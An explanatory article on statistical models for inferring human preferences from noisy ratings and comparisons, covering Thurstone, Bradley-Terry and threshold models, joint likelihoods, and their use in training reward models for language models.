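# Inferring human preferences from noisy ratings and comparisons when the error model is unknown

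## Ratings, comparisons and models of human error

Preference inference is the statistical problem of estimating how much a person values things from their answers to questions about them. Psychologists studied it in the 1920s using handwriting samples and children's drawings. Food technologists and market researchers use it to choose between products, and AI developers now use it to train language models on human judgements.

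The answers are usually ratings or comparisons. A rating is an absolute judgement of one item, such as a thumbs up or 4 out of 5. A comparison is a choice of the better of two items. An item can be anything a person can judge, such as a wine, an essay or a chatbot's response.

Ratings and comparisons both contain errors. A teacher who marks the same essay twice may give it two different marks, and a taster who prefers the first of two wines today may pick the other tomorrow. To infer what a person values from such answers, an analyst needs an error model, a rule that specifies how likely each answer is, given how much the person values each item. This model is unknown, so the analyst has to assume one or estimate it from the same answers used to infer the person's values.

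### Utility, noise and the Thurstone model

The goal is to infer utility, an unobserved number that represents how much a person values an item. The idea comes from economics. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) explains that a person whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions, such as never preferring both x to y and y to x, behaves as if each item had a number and they always chose the item with the higher one. People often break these conditions, so random utility models add noise, a random error that makes the value a person perceives on one occasion differ from the item's utility. The noise scale is the standard deviation of this error, in units of utility.

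The oldest model of this kind still in wide use comes from Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Thurstone started from the fact that an observer who compares the same two specimens on successive occasions will give different answers. He concluded that the impression a specimen makes fluctuates around a most common value, and that the observer reports whichever specimen makes the stronger impression on that occasion. In present terms, the person chooses the item whose utility plus noise is higher, and the noise follows a normal distribution. The general version gives each item its own noise scale, because some items are harder to judge than others.

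Thurstone's general law also has room for a correlation between the two errors in a single comparison, and there were reasons to expect it in either direction. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens. Against that, one unusually fine specimen can make its neighbour look worse. For complicated things like handwriting Thurstone thought it safe to set the correlation to zero. The simplest version, which Thurstone labelled Case V and recommended for "rather coarse scaling", also gives every item the same noise scale σ. It leads to

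P(A beats B) = Φ( (u(A) − u(B)) / (σ√2) ),

where u stands for utility and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The √2 is there because two independent errors enter each comparison, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of σ√2.

Suppose one person compares three items, A, B and C, with utilities 1, 0 and −1, and each judgement of an item has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that A beats B is Φ(1/√2) = Φ(0.71), or 0.76. The chance that A beats C is Φ(2/√2) = Φ(1.41), or 0.92. The person therefore picks the worse item about one time in four when the items are one unit apart, and about one time in thirteen when they are two units apart. The model's main prediction about error is that people make more mistakes when the items are closer in utility.

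For a single observer, Thurstone treated the normal distribution of judgements as a consequence of how the scale is defined rather than as an assumption. A scale of perceived merit exists only in the judgements, so one can space it to make the fluctuations for one item normal. As Thurstone acknowledged, when several items share a scale, the spacing that makes one item's fluctuations normal may not do so for another, and normality becomes a claim that data can contradict.

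### The Bradley-Terry model

A link function is the curve that turns a difference in utility into a probability of choosing the better item. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give two minimal conditions for one. It must rise as the difference grows, and the chances of A beating B and of B beating A must add up to one, which forces the curve through one half when the utilities are equal. Thurstone's model has a link function cut from the normal distribution. The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic curve instead:

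P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B)))).

The multiplier β (beta) measures the person's reliability. When β is zero, they choose at random, and when it is large, they pick the better item almost every time. Kaufmann and colleagues use only values from zero upwards, but the formula also works for negative values, which describe someone who tends to pick the worse item, perhaps because they misread which button means what. The noise scale describes the same property inversely, so doubling it has the same effect as halving β. If the person in the example had a noise scale of 2 instead of 1, A would beat B only 64% of the time.

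The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model in the late 1920s for chess tournaments, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects two dozen ways to derive it. Perhaps the easiest to grasp starts from the rule that odds multiply. In the example, the odds of A over B are 0.76 to 0.24, or about 3.2 to 1, and the odds of B over C are the same. If odds multiply, A should beat C at about 10 to 1, a probability of 0.91. Requiring this rule to hold for every set of three items gives the Bradley-Terry model. Another derivation, closer to Thurstone's approach, keeps the assumption of utility plus noise but draws the noise from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on one side.

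Thurstone's model gave 0.92 for the same pair, and the gap between 0.91 and 0.92 is typical. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) found that the two models "give very similar results in applications" and likened the choice between them to the choice between two standard curves in biological assay. Their predictions differ more in the tails. For two items four units of utility apart, the normal curve predicts about two wrong choices in a thousand comparisons, while a logistic curve with β set at 1.15, to match the normal curve at 0.76, predicts ten.

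Neither curve accounts for plain inattention, because under both of them errors almost disappear when the items are far enough apart. Kaufmann and colleagues describe how Christiano and colleagues dealt with this in 2017, in early work on training AI systems from human comparisons, by assuming that people follow the Bradley-Terry model 90% of the time and answer at random the other 10%. Under that assumption, people choose the better item at most 95% of the time, however obvious the choice.

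### Ratings and thresholds

A rating involves one item and one error, but it brings in something that comparisons lack, namely the person's own idea of what "good" or "4 out of 5" means. The threshold model deals with this. The person perceives the item's utility plus noise and checks where that value falls among a set of cut-off points. A threshold is the level of perceived utility at which the person moves from one rating category to the next. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) write the probability of category k as the difference between two values of a cumulative curve,

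P(rating = k) = Φ(τ(k) − u) − Φ(τ(k−1) − u),

where τ(k) is the threshold at the top of category k and the noise scale is 1. The lowest category has no floor and the highest has no ceiling.

Give the person in the example three categories, bad, middling and good, with thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5. The person rates A good when 1 plus noise exceeds 0.5, which happens with probability Φ(0.5), or 0.69. The full set of chances is:

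| Item | Utility | Bad | Middling | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| B | 0 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| C | −1 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

The thresholds between rating categories need not be equally spaced. Bürkner and Vuorre point out that in a respondent's mind "completely disagree" may be much closer to "moderately disagree" than "moderately disagree" is to "moderately agree". Averaging the category numbers as if they were equally spaced can therefore distort the size of a difference between two groups, and sometimes reverse its direction.

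Thresholds also vary from person to person. Suppose a stricter judge has the same utilities and noise, but thresholds at 0.5 and 1.5. This judge rates A good only 31% of the time, and the row for A becomes identical to the row for B in the table. Nobody could tell a strict judge who likes A from a lenient one who is indifferent to it from the ratings of A alone. Selker, van den Bergh and colleagues (2019), in *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings*, took threshold settings from the range they had estimated for 97 people in a memory experiment and simulated nine sets of ratings that differed only in those settings. The histograms looked quite different, although the simulated ability to recognise a word was the same in all nine.

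The same method works for graded comparisons, where people say that one answer is "slightly better" or "significantly better" than the other. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) places the thresholds on the difference in utility and uses the logistic curve instead of the normal one.

### From answers back to utilities

The likelihood of a set of utilities is the probability, under the error model, that a person with those utilities would give the observed answers. Maximum likelihood estimation means choosing the utilities with the highest likelihood.

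Bradley works through a taste test in which people made 372 comparisons among four variants of a product. Variant 2 beat variant 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons and won most of its others too. The fitted model gives each variant a "worth", which is the exponential of its utility when β is 1. The four worths were 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14. Nobody compared variants 3 and 4 directly, but the model can still predict that variant 3 has about a 62% chance of winning, 0.23 / (0.23 + 0.14), because people had compared both with variants 1 and 2. This prediction depends wholly on the error model being right. Bradley checked the model's fit and found no reason to doubt it.

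Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, applies these models to AI systems. Nobody can write a formula for a good chatbot answer, and asking people to score every answer during training would be slow and expensive, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes. So developers collect a limited number of human judgements and use them to train a reward model, a network that predicts the utility of an answer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Usually, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model is trained to maximise the Bradley-Terry likelihood of their choices, with β left at 1. Reward models can also be trained on ratings. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) took about 186,000 reactions of chatbot users to single answers and sorted them into four levels, from explicit rejection to explicit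 satisfaction. A reward model trained on these reactions matched or beat conventional ones on several benchmarks.

The judgements used to train reward models are noisy. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a project in which the people who compared answers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, even after screening. Random error could produce all of the disagreement, without any difference in values. If two people have identical utilities and each independently picks the better answer 84% of the time, they will agree on about 73% of pairs.

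Sometimes, though, conflicting answers reflect a real difference in preference. Bradley describes two judges who tasted roast pork from pigs on three different diets and compared each pair of diets five times. One judge chose the first diet in one of its ten comparisons, and the other chose it in seven. Pooling their answers makes the diets look much alike, which describes neither judge well. For this reason, the example of A, B and C uses only one person. It also includes only errors that have no direction, although some mistakes do lean one way. For example, Peng and colleagues found users who complained when a chatbot had correctly refused a request.

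### How much the analyst knows about the errors

The discussion so far has assumed that the error model is known. How hard it is to infer utilities depends on how much of that model the analyst knows.

In the best case, the analyst knows that the noise is normal with a scale of 1 and that the thresholds are at −0.5 and 0.5, and can find the utilities by running the formulas in reverse. If A beats B in 76% of a long series of comparisons, the gap in utility is √2 times the normal score for 0.76, which is 1. Analysts rarely know this much about the errors. One way to find out is to have the person judge items whose utilities the analyst already knows and measure the errors directly. Kaufmann and colleagues report an experiment that estimated reliability this way, but they add that no such items exist for most tasks.

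More often the analyst knows or assumes the form of the model but not its parameters. For example, the noise may be assumed normal, but its scale and the thresholds must be estimated from the same answers as the utilities. Thurstone's original law already posed this problem. If one specimen sets the zero point and the unit, five specimens leave nine unknowns, and the ten possible pairs give ten observed proportions, just enough to estimate them. Builders of reward models have often set the numbers by hand instead. For Llama 2, Meta's language model, the developers tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four grades of preference, while Afsharrad and colleagues learn the corresponding thresholds from the data. Comparisons alone cannot determine every parameter. For example, A wins 76% of the time whether the gap and the noise scale are both 1 or both 2.

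In the hardest case the form is unknown too, and the analyst knows little more than that better items tend to win. The answers still carry some information about the shape of the curve. Suppose the person in the example has made many comparisons, preferring A to B 76% of the time and B to C equally often. Under a straight-line link function, where the probability rises evenly with the difference in utility until it reaches one, A would always beat C. In fact C wins about one time in thirteen, which rules out the straight line. The logistic curve is much harder to rule out. It puts A's chance against C at 0.91, while the true figure is 0.92, and distinguishing the two with any confidence would take about two thousand comparisons of that pair.

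## Putting ratings and comparisons on one scale when the error model is known

A person who rates some items and compares others gives two kinds of evidence about the same utilities. An analyst can combine them by converting one kind into the other, for example by counting the higher-rated of two items as the winner of a comparison. Pearce and Erosheva (2022) point out in *A Unified Statistical Learning Model for Rankings and Scores* that conversion can lose information and that the result may depend on the conversion rule. If two items are both rated 4 out of 5, neither wins, and if one is rated 5, it wins whether the other is rated 1 or 4, so the size of the gap is lost. An analyst who knows the error model doesn't need to convert the data, because the model gives the probability of each rating and each comparison given the utilities.

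### The joint likelihood

Suppose that, once the utilities are fixed, the errors in separate answers are independent. The probability of the whole set of answers is then the product of the probabilities of the single answers. This gives a joint likelihood with a rating part and a comparison part:

L(u) = ∏ [Φ(τ(k) − u(i)) − Φ(τ(k−1) − u(i))] × ∏ Φ((u(i) − u(j)) / √2).

The first product has one factor for each time the person put item i in category k. The second has one factor for each time the person chose item i over item j. The same utilities appear in both products, so the ratings and comparisons both constrain them.

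Take the person from the earlier example, whose noise scale is 1 and whose thresholds are at −0.5 and 0.5, but suppose that the analyst does not know the utilities. A beats B in three of four comparisons, B beats C in three of four, and the person rates B once, as middling. With a, b and c for the three utilities, the joint likelihood is

L = [Φ(0.5 − b) − Φ(−0.5 − b)] × Φ((a − b)/√2)³ × Φ((b − a)/√2) × Φ((b − c)/√2)³ × Φ((c − b)/√2).

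The comparison factors depend only on the gaps between items, so adding the same amount to all three values leaves them unchanged, and the comparisons alone can't determine the overall level. The comparison factors are largest when the model predicts the observed win rate of 75% for each compared pair, which requires a gap of √2 × 0.674, or 0.95. The rating determines the overall level. Its factor is largest when b is 0, halfway between the two thresholds, so the estimates are 0.95 for A, 0 for B and −0.95 for C.

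Now the person rates B a second time and calls it good. The rating part becomes the chance of "middling" times the chance of "good", which peaks when B is 0.72. The comparison part still peaks at gaps of 0.95, so the estimate for A rises to 1.67 and the estimate for C rises to −0.23, although the person has never rated either. If the person had not compared A with B, the new rating of B would not have affected the estimate for A.

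Finally, the person rates A as middling, which fits badly with its estimate of 1.67. The rating pulls A down to 0.70, B to 0.31 and C to −0.65. The gap between A and B shrinks to 0.39, a compromise between the comparisons, which favour A, and the ratings, which slightly favour B.

| Answers so far | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight comparisons; B rated middling | 0.95 | 0.00 | −0.95 |
| B also rated good | 1.67 | 0.72 | −0.23 |
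| A also rated middling | 0.70 | 0.31 | −0.65 |

The analyst doesn't have to decide how many ratings a comparison is worth, because the noise scales determine the weights. If this person's ratings were noisier than their comparisons, each rating factor would be a flatter curve and would change the estimates less. A wrong noise scale therefore produces wrong weights.

These indirect effects can reach items several comparisons away. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) combines thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings with comparisons to pick the best few items from a large pool, using a model that allows the two kinds of answer to differ in accuracy. Suppose A has beaten B, and C has beaten D. If B then beats C, B's estimated utility rises, which raises A's, and C's falls, which lowers D's. After a more complicated series of comparisons, a single rating of B can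 even reverse the estimated order of A and D. Goldberger and Rudi also report making the mistake of rewarding any reduction in uncertainty, which leads an algorithm to collect too many ratings. Ratings reduce the uncertainty about every item partly by revealing the average utility, but knowing the average doesn't help find the best items, because shifting every utility by the same amount leaves their order unchanged.

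### SCoRa: a rating as a comparison

The joint likelihood above uses separate formulas for ratings and comparisons, but *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) uses one formula for both. Its model, SCoRa (Scoring from Comparisons and Ratings), treats a rating as a comparison between the item and a fictitious item. A thumbs up means that the real item won. The model learns the fictitious item's utility, θ, along with the real items' utilities.

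Comparisons come first. Each one produces a number r, which is positive if the person prefers item i to item j and may be larger for a stronger preference. The probability of the answer r is proportional to

f(r) × exp(r(u(i) − u(j))).

The function f, which Fageot and colleagues call the root law, is the distribution of answers when the two items have equal utility. The exponential shifts probability towards answers that favour the better item. If the only possible answers are 1 and −1, and both are equally likely when the items have equal utility, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model with β equal to 2. A uniform f describes a slider on which every position is equally likely when the items have equal utility.

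A rating t follows the same formula, with θ in place of u(j) and its own root law g. SCoRa learns only the baseline θ, however many grades the rating scale has. The root law and the numbers that code the grades determine everything else. The threshold model is more flexible because each boundary between grades can lie anywhere.

The last ingredient is a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before any answers arrive. SCoRa gives every utility, and θ, a normal prior centred on zero. The estimate is the set of values with the highest posterior probability, which is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. Finding it means minimising this loss:

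ℒ(u, θ) = Σ u(i)²/(2σ²) + θ²/(2σ₀²)
 + Σ [K_f(u(i) − u(j)) − r(u(i) − u(j))]
 + Σ [K_g(u(i) − θ) − t(u(i) − θ)].

The first line comes from the prior, in which the utilities have standard deviation σ and the baseline has standard deviation σ₀. The second line sums over comparisons and the third over ratings. K_f(x) is the logarithm of the average of exp(rx) when r follows the root law f, and K_g is the same for g. K_f and K_g make the probabilities add up to one. When the only possible answers are 1 and −1, each term in the second line is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss plus a constant. This version fits a separate utility for each item, but SCoRa can also build utilities from known features of the items, such as their topic.

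The loss has exactly one minimum. K_f and K_g are convex, meaning that they never curve downwards, and the terms in r and t are linear, so their sum is also convex. It therefore has no separate local minima, though it could still be lowest along a whole line. Without the prior it would be, because adding the same amount to θ and to every utility changes no difference. The estimate for an item that won every comparison would also grow without limit. The prior's squared terms prevent both problems because they curve upwards in every direction. The uniqueness therefore comes partly from the analyst's assumption that utilities lie around zero. When items have no features, the prior forces the estimates to satisfy θ = −(σ₀²/σ²) × Σ u(i), whatever the person answered.

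Fageot and colleagues also prove that the estimates are monotone. If the person changes one comparison in favour of A over B, the estimated gap between A and B cannot shrink, and if they raise a rating of A, the gap between A and the baseline cannot shrink. The effect of adding an answer depends on what the model predicted. On a slider, a new answer that weakly favours A over B narrows the gap between them if the model predicted a strong preference for A. If the only possible answers are 1 and −1, a new answer that favours A always widens the gap.

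Lipschitz resilience limits the harm that a few bad answers can do. It means that the distance between the utilities estimated from two datasets is at most a constant times the number of answers one would have to add, remove or change to turn one dataset into the other. For items without features, answers coded between −1 and 1 and prior variances of 1, the constant is 4. This bound is loose for utilities with a typical spread of 1, but it guarantees that the harm grows at most linearly with the number of bad answers. A tighter prior lowers the constant but shrinks every estimate towards zero.

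### When a mix of answers helped

All of the experiments with SCoRa used synthetic data. Fageot and colleagues invented utilities for 100 items, simulated the answers with SCoRa's own formulas and measured how well the estimates correlated with the true values. In the first set of experiments, each rating or comparison used the same amount of the budget, the utilities followed a normal distribution, and the program chose items and pairs at random. Ratings alone, comparisons alone and an even split all approached a perfect correlation as the budget grew. Comparisons alone did slightly better, but the three results were almost the same at each budget, so mixing brought no benefit. Fitting the model with a normal root law instead of the correct uniform one hardly changed the results.

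Fageot and colleagues then looked for conditions in which mixing ratings and comparisons would work better than using either alone. They drew utilities from a Cauchy distribution, whose heavy tails put a few items far above the rest, and weighted the correlation so heavily towards the best items that mistakes about ordinary ones hardly counted. They also made comparisons more expensive than ratings, and collected the ratings first so they could aim the comparisons at promising items. In the most striking experiment, a comparison cost eight times as much as a rating, both kinds of answer had only two options, and the items fell into five known clusters. At the largest budget, 100,000 units, ratings alone or comparisons alone gave a weighted correlation of about 0.6, while a mix gave over 0.9. The split hardly mattered as long as each kind of answer received at least a tenth of the budget.

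The ratings failed because they saturate. An item 5 units above the baseline gets a thumbs up 99.995% of the time, so even 1,000 ratings would probably not distinguish it from an item 10 units above. One comparison between the two would almost certainly show which is better. The largest budget, used only for ratings, provides 1,000 per item, but Fageot and colleagues concede that nobody could realistically collect several independent ratings of one item from the same user.

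The comparison-only condition was also at a disadvantage because it lacked both the information in the ratings and their help in choosing which pairs to compare. A further simulation removed the second disadvantage by using comparisons to guide the choice of pairs. It used five-grade ratings, and each comparison took three times as much of the budget as a rating. Starting with ratings still gave the best result, with the budget split roughly evenly, but the improvement was smaller. The case for mixing therefore depends on ratings using less of the budget than comparisons, on the top items being of special interest, and on being able to use earlier answers to choose later questions.

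### Tests with human judgements

People can sometimes compare two items faster than they can rate one. For a large collection of distorted photographs, Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2019), in *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale*, found that people took an average of 7.7 seconds to rate an image and 3.4 seconds to compare two. This advantage may not hold for long texts, because people have to read both texts to compare them, while they can take in two photographs at a glance.

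Their model puts both kinds of judgement on a scale where one unit is the difference at which 75% of people choose the better image. Comparisons follow Thurstone's Case V. Ratings are marks on a continuous scale, so the model needs no thresholds. It assumes that multiplying a rating by *a* and adding *b* gives the image's utility plus normal noise. A third number, *c*, is the ratio of the rating noise scale to the comparison noise scale. The analyst assumes this form for the error model, then estimates *a*, *b*, *c* and the utilities together from the answers by maximising the product of the comparison likelihood, the rating likelihood and a weak prior on the utilities.

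The fitted value of c was 1.5 for a set of compressed videos and 1.24 for the photographs. It was 0.8 for another image collection, LIVE, so ratings were more precise than comparisons there. Because this noise ratio varies between datasets, an analyst cannot reuse the value from one project in the next. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues suggest estimating c in a small pilot study before choosing which questions to ask.

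The straight line fit both the videos and the photographs well, except for a few very poor photographs that scored lower in the comparisons than in the ratings. A test also found no clear evidence against the assumption of equal noise. Comparing distorted versions of two different pictures should be harder than comparing two versions of the same picture, but across ten groups of images, the harder comparisons were not clearly noisier.

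Ratings can also connect groups of items that nobody has compared with each other. If people compare only versions of the same photograph, each photograph gets its own scale with its own zero, and no calculation can align them. Rating items from every group solves the problem. In one set of judgements, people had estimated ages from portraits, and their comparisons fell into separate groups that could not be put on a common scale. With the ratings added, the model could use these comparisons after all, and its error was lower than with ratings alone. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues ran the same check on three more tasks with known answers:

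| Task | Error, ratings only | Error, comparisons only | Error, both | Fitted c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 0.258 | 0.304 | 0.189 | 0.91 |
| Ages from portraits | 0.442 | not possible | 0.388 | 0.76 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 0.602 | 0.316 | 0.334 | 1.74 |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 0.785 | 0.953 | 0.892 | 0.81 |

Combining ratings and comparisons gave the lowest error for distances and ages, but did slightly worse than the better of the two alone for piano notes and spelling. If the error model were exactly right, the extra answers would help on average, because the likelihood would give the noisier ones little weight. A worse result on one task may be due to chance, or the straight line and the single noise ratio may describe the answers poorly.

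### Rankings with scores

Panels that award grants often score all the proposals and then rank their favourites. The Mallows-Binomial model of Pearce and Erosheva combines the two, again by multiplying a likelihood for the scores by one for the rankings. Each proposal j has a quality p(j) between 0 and 1, with lower values better. Its score, from 0 to M, follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in M tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p(j). The probability of a ranking is proportional to exp(−λd), where d is the number of pairs that the ranking puts in the wrong order, judged by their qualities, and λ measures how closely the judges agree.

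The ranking part uses only the order of the qualities, so two proposals next to each other in the true order are equally likely to swap places whether they are almost tied or far apart. This contradicts the basic idea that people confuse similar items more often. *Modeling Preferences* (Pearce and Erosheva, 2023) replaces this part with a model from the Bradley-Terry family, in which the chance of ranking one proposal above another depends on the difference in quality. The new version also handles comparisons of two items and judges who have each seen different proposals. The scores fix the zero and the unit of the scale, so the qualities and the agreement parameter are identifiable, meaning unlimited data would reveal them. The binomial distribution is still a strong assumption because it has no separate noise scale, so a proposal's average score determines how widely its scores vary.

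Both versions assume that a judge's scores and ranking are independent once the qualities are fixed. *Integrating Rankings into Quantized Scores in Peer Review* (2022) lists this assumption among its differences from the Mallows-Binomial model and notes that reviewers usually report both at the same time. A reviewer who has misunderstood a proof will give the paper a low score and a low rank for the same reason. The product then counts one mistake as two separate pieces of evidence, which makes the estimate look more certain than it is. The judges in Pearce and Erosheva's grant data discussed their scores openly before ranking the proposals in private. The discussion gave them a chance to change their minds, but any misunderstanding it failed to correct would still carry over into their rankings.

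### Ratings and comparisons in reward models

A reward model can learn from both ratings and comparisons without a joint likelihood. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate two chatbot answers to the same prompt on a five-point scale, then say which was better and by how much. The strength of the preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, people still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, a preference that a comparison inferred from those ratings would have missed.

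Wang and colleagues trained several versions of the same language model as reward models and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Training on the helpfulness ratings alone gave 93.0%. Training on comparisons alone gave 91.5% with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and 92.7% when slight, clear and strong preferences counted one, two and three times. The best way to combine the two was to train on the ratings first and then on the weighted comparisons, which gave 93.7%. Extrapolating the change in the network's weights between the two stages raised this to 94.1%.

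The gain from 93.0% to 93.7% amounts to about twenty of the test's 2,985 pairs, if all pairs count equally. It also meant giving up the common scale. The loss in the second stage contained only comparisons, so the ratings mattered only through the starting point, and nothing kept the scores at the level the ratings had set. The model trained on ratings mostly gave scores between 0 and 4, where 4 meant perfectly helpful. The final model's scores on the test ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and were meaningful only relative to other answers to the same prompt. A joint likelihood would have kept both ratings and comparisons in the loss throughout training.

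In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) called RewardBench no longer relevant for the strongest reward models, because top scores had passed 95% and accidental features revealed some of the answers. On a harder test, RM-Bench, the combined model from 2024 scored 70.7%, while a new model trained only on graded comparisons scored 82.4%. The new model also used a newer base model and different data, so the result is not evidence against ratings. It does suggest that the choice of base model and data can matter far more than combining ratings with comparisons, which gained 0.7 points.

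### Learning the thresholds of graded comparisons

Counting a strong preference three times is a rule of thumb with no error model behind it. The ordinal regression of Afsharrad and colleagues, with its thresholds on the difference in utility, supplies one. The probability that the grade is k or lower, counting up from "B much better" to "A much better", is

P(grade ≤ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ζ(k) − (u(A) − u(B))))),

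where ζ(k) is the threshold at the top of grade k. Suppose there are five grades with thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and A is one unit better than B. The person then calls A much better 27% of the time, slightly better 35%, and about equal to B 20%. The remaining 18% of answers favour B. Training fits the thresholds and the reward model together by maximum likelihood.

Maximizing this likelihood can make the utilities and thresholds grow without limit, as would happen in SCoRa without a prior. If the reward model puts every training pair in the right grade, doubling all the utilities and thresholds makes the observed grades more probable. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this by penalizing large thresholds. They also tried forcing the thresholds to be symmetric, so that "A much better" requires the same gap as "B much better" in the other direction.

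Afsharrad and colleagues tested the method on two datasets, three base models and two benchmarks. The symmetric version had the highest average score in seven of the twelve combinations, and another version with learned thresholds had the highest in one. Methods with hand-set margins, weights or probabilities scored highest in the other four. Learning the thresholds made more difference to predictions of how strongly people preferred an answer. On new comparisons, the symmetric version came within one grade of the human judgement 72.5% of the time. Conventional reward models did so at most 48.7% of the time, even with thresholds fitted to the models' finished scores.

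Learned thresholds can also compensate for consistent misuse of the scale. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted every training label by one grade, accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. They also claim that the ordinal model's errors were smaller. When it preferred the wrong answer, its two scores differed by 0.5 on average, against 3.8 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. This comparison is harder to assess because the penalty on thresholds also holds down the scale of the ordinal model's utilities. The two gaps are therefore in different units, and part of the improvement may be an effect of scale. The number of errors, which does not depend on the units, also fell from 433 to 282.

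## How much a rating or a comparison reveals

Someone planning a study has to decide whether to ask for ratings or comparisons, and about which items, before there are any answers to weight in the joint likelihood. The decision depends on how much a single answer narrows down the utilities. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information.

### Fisher information in one answer

Take two items whose utilities differ by an unknown gap d, and write P(x; d) for the probability of answer x. The Fisher information in one answer is

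I(d) = Σ P(x; d) × (slope of log P(x; d) as d changes)²,

summed over the possible answers. It is large when a small change in the gap would noticeably change the answers. Information from independent answers adds up. After many answers, the standard error of the estimated gap is about one divided by the square root of the total, so halving the error takes four times as much information.

A comparison has two possible answers. Under Thurstone's model, with noise scale s for each item, its information is

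I(d) = φ(z)² / (2s² × Φ(z) × Φ(−z)), where z = d / (s√2)

and φ(z) is the height of the normal bell curve at z. For two items of equal utility, φ(0)² is 1/(2π) and each answer has probability one half, which leaves 1/(πs²), or about 0.32/s².

Now let the person rate both items instead, by marking a continuous line whose relation to utility the analyst knows. Each rating is the item's utility plus noise of scale t. Subtracting one rating from the other gives the gap plus an error with variance 2t², so the two ratings together carry 1/(2t²). The comparison carries more if 1/(πs²) exceeds 1/(2t²), which means

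s < √(2/π) × t ≈ 0.80t.

If both kinds of answer are equally noisy, a comparison of two items carries only 64% as much information as ratings of both, because it records which item seemed better but not by how much. Coarse rating scales also lose information. Item B in the running example lies midway between the thresholds of a three-category scale, and rating it on that scale gives 80% as much information as a mark on a continuous line. For items close to the threshold between thumbs down and thumbs up, two thumbs ratings carry exactly as much information as one comparison with the same noise.

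All this holds for near equals. As the items move apart, a comparison becomes less informative:

| Gap, in units of s | Chance of choosing the better item | Information, relative to equal items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 76% | 83% |
| 2 | 92% | 47% |
| 3 | 98% | 17% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 4% |

When two items are three noise units apart, a comparison gives about a sixth as much information about the size of the gap as it does when they are nearly equal. This is because the person nearly always picks the better item, and would also do so if the gap were somewhat larger. Ratings on a continuous scale don't lose this information unless they reach the end of the scale.

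A more accurate judge is therefore not always more useful. For a fixed gap between two items, reducing the noise adds information until the judge is right about 94% of the time. Beyond that, mistakes become so rare that the comparisons still show the order of the items but provide less and less information about the size of the gap.

The 0.80 rule comes from weighing one comparison against two ratings. If the budget limits the number of answers instead, a comparison of two nearly equal items is worth choosing as long as s is at most 1.13t. With many nearly equal items and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, this limit drops back to 0.80t, because each rating helps place an item relative to all the others.

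### How noisy and how fast people are

If people compared two things by rating each in their heads and subtracting, comparisons would never be the better choice, because anyone can turn two ratings into a comparison by checking which is higher. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this argument in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They recruited 100 workers for each task and randomly assigned each worker either to give a number for every item or to see the items in pairs and pick the one with the larger value. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the mistakes in both sets, with a tie as half a mistake.

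The figures below come from the 2016 journal version by Shah and co-authors, which revised several of the original figures. Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so the table shows how often workers disagreed about them.

| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, numbers | Median time, comparisons | Median time, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
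| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Product taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct comparisons had the lower error in six of the seven tasks, although the two-point differences for spelling and taglines could easily be due to chance. People evidently don't compare two items by rating each one and subtracting the ratings.

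A lower error rate means that s is smaller than t, but not necessarily smaller than 0.80t. One can roughly estimate the ratio of s to t by assuming that the gaps between items in a task follow a normal distribution. The error rate then equals arctan(r)/π, where r is the noise in the difference divided by the spread of the gaps. On this assumption, s is about 0.3t for circles, 0.6t for piano notes, 0.7t for ages and 0.8t for distances and spelling. Comparisons would then reveal clearly more than ratings in three tasks and about as much in two. The noise ratios that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues fitted for the same kinds of task look less favourable to comparisons, with ratings more precise for ages, distances and spelling. The ratio evidently depends a good deal on how one estimates it.

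The times also need careful interpretation because they cover a whole set of items. If each photograph appears once, ten photographs require ten numbers but only five comparisons. On that assumption, a comparison took about six seconds and a number took about seven, so most of the time saved came from needing fewer answers. Across the seven tasks, a comparison would have taken between 44% and 73% as long as the two numbers it replaced. If a comparison takes half as long as two numbers, the break-even point rises from 0.80t to 1.13t.

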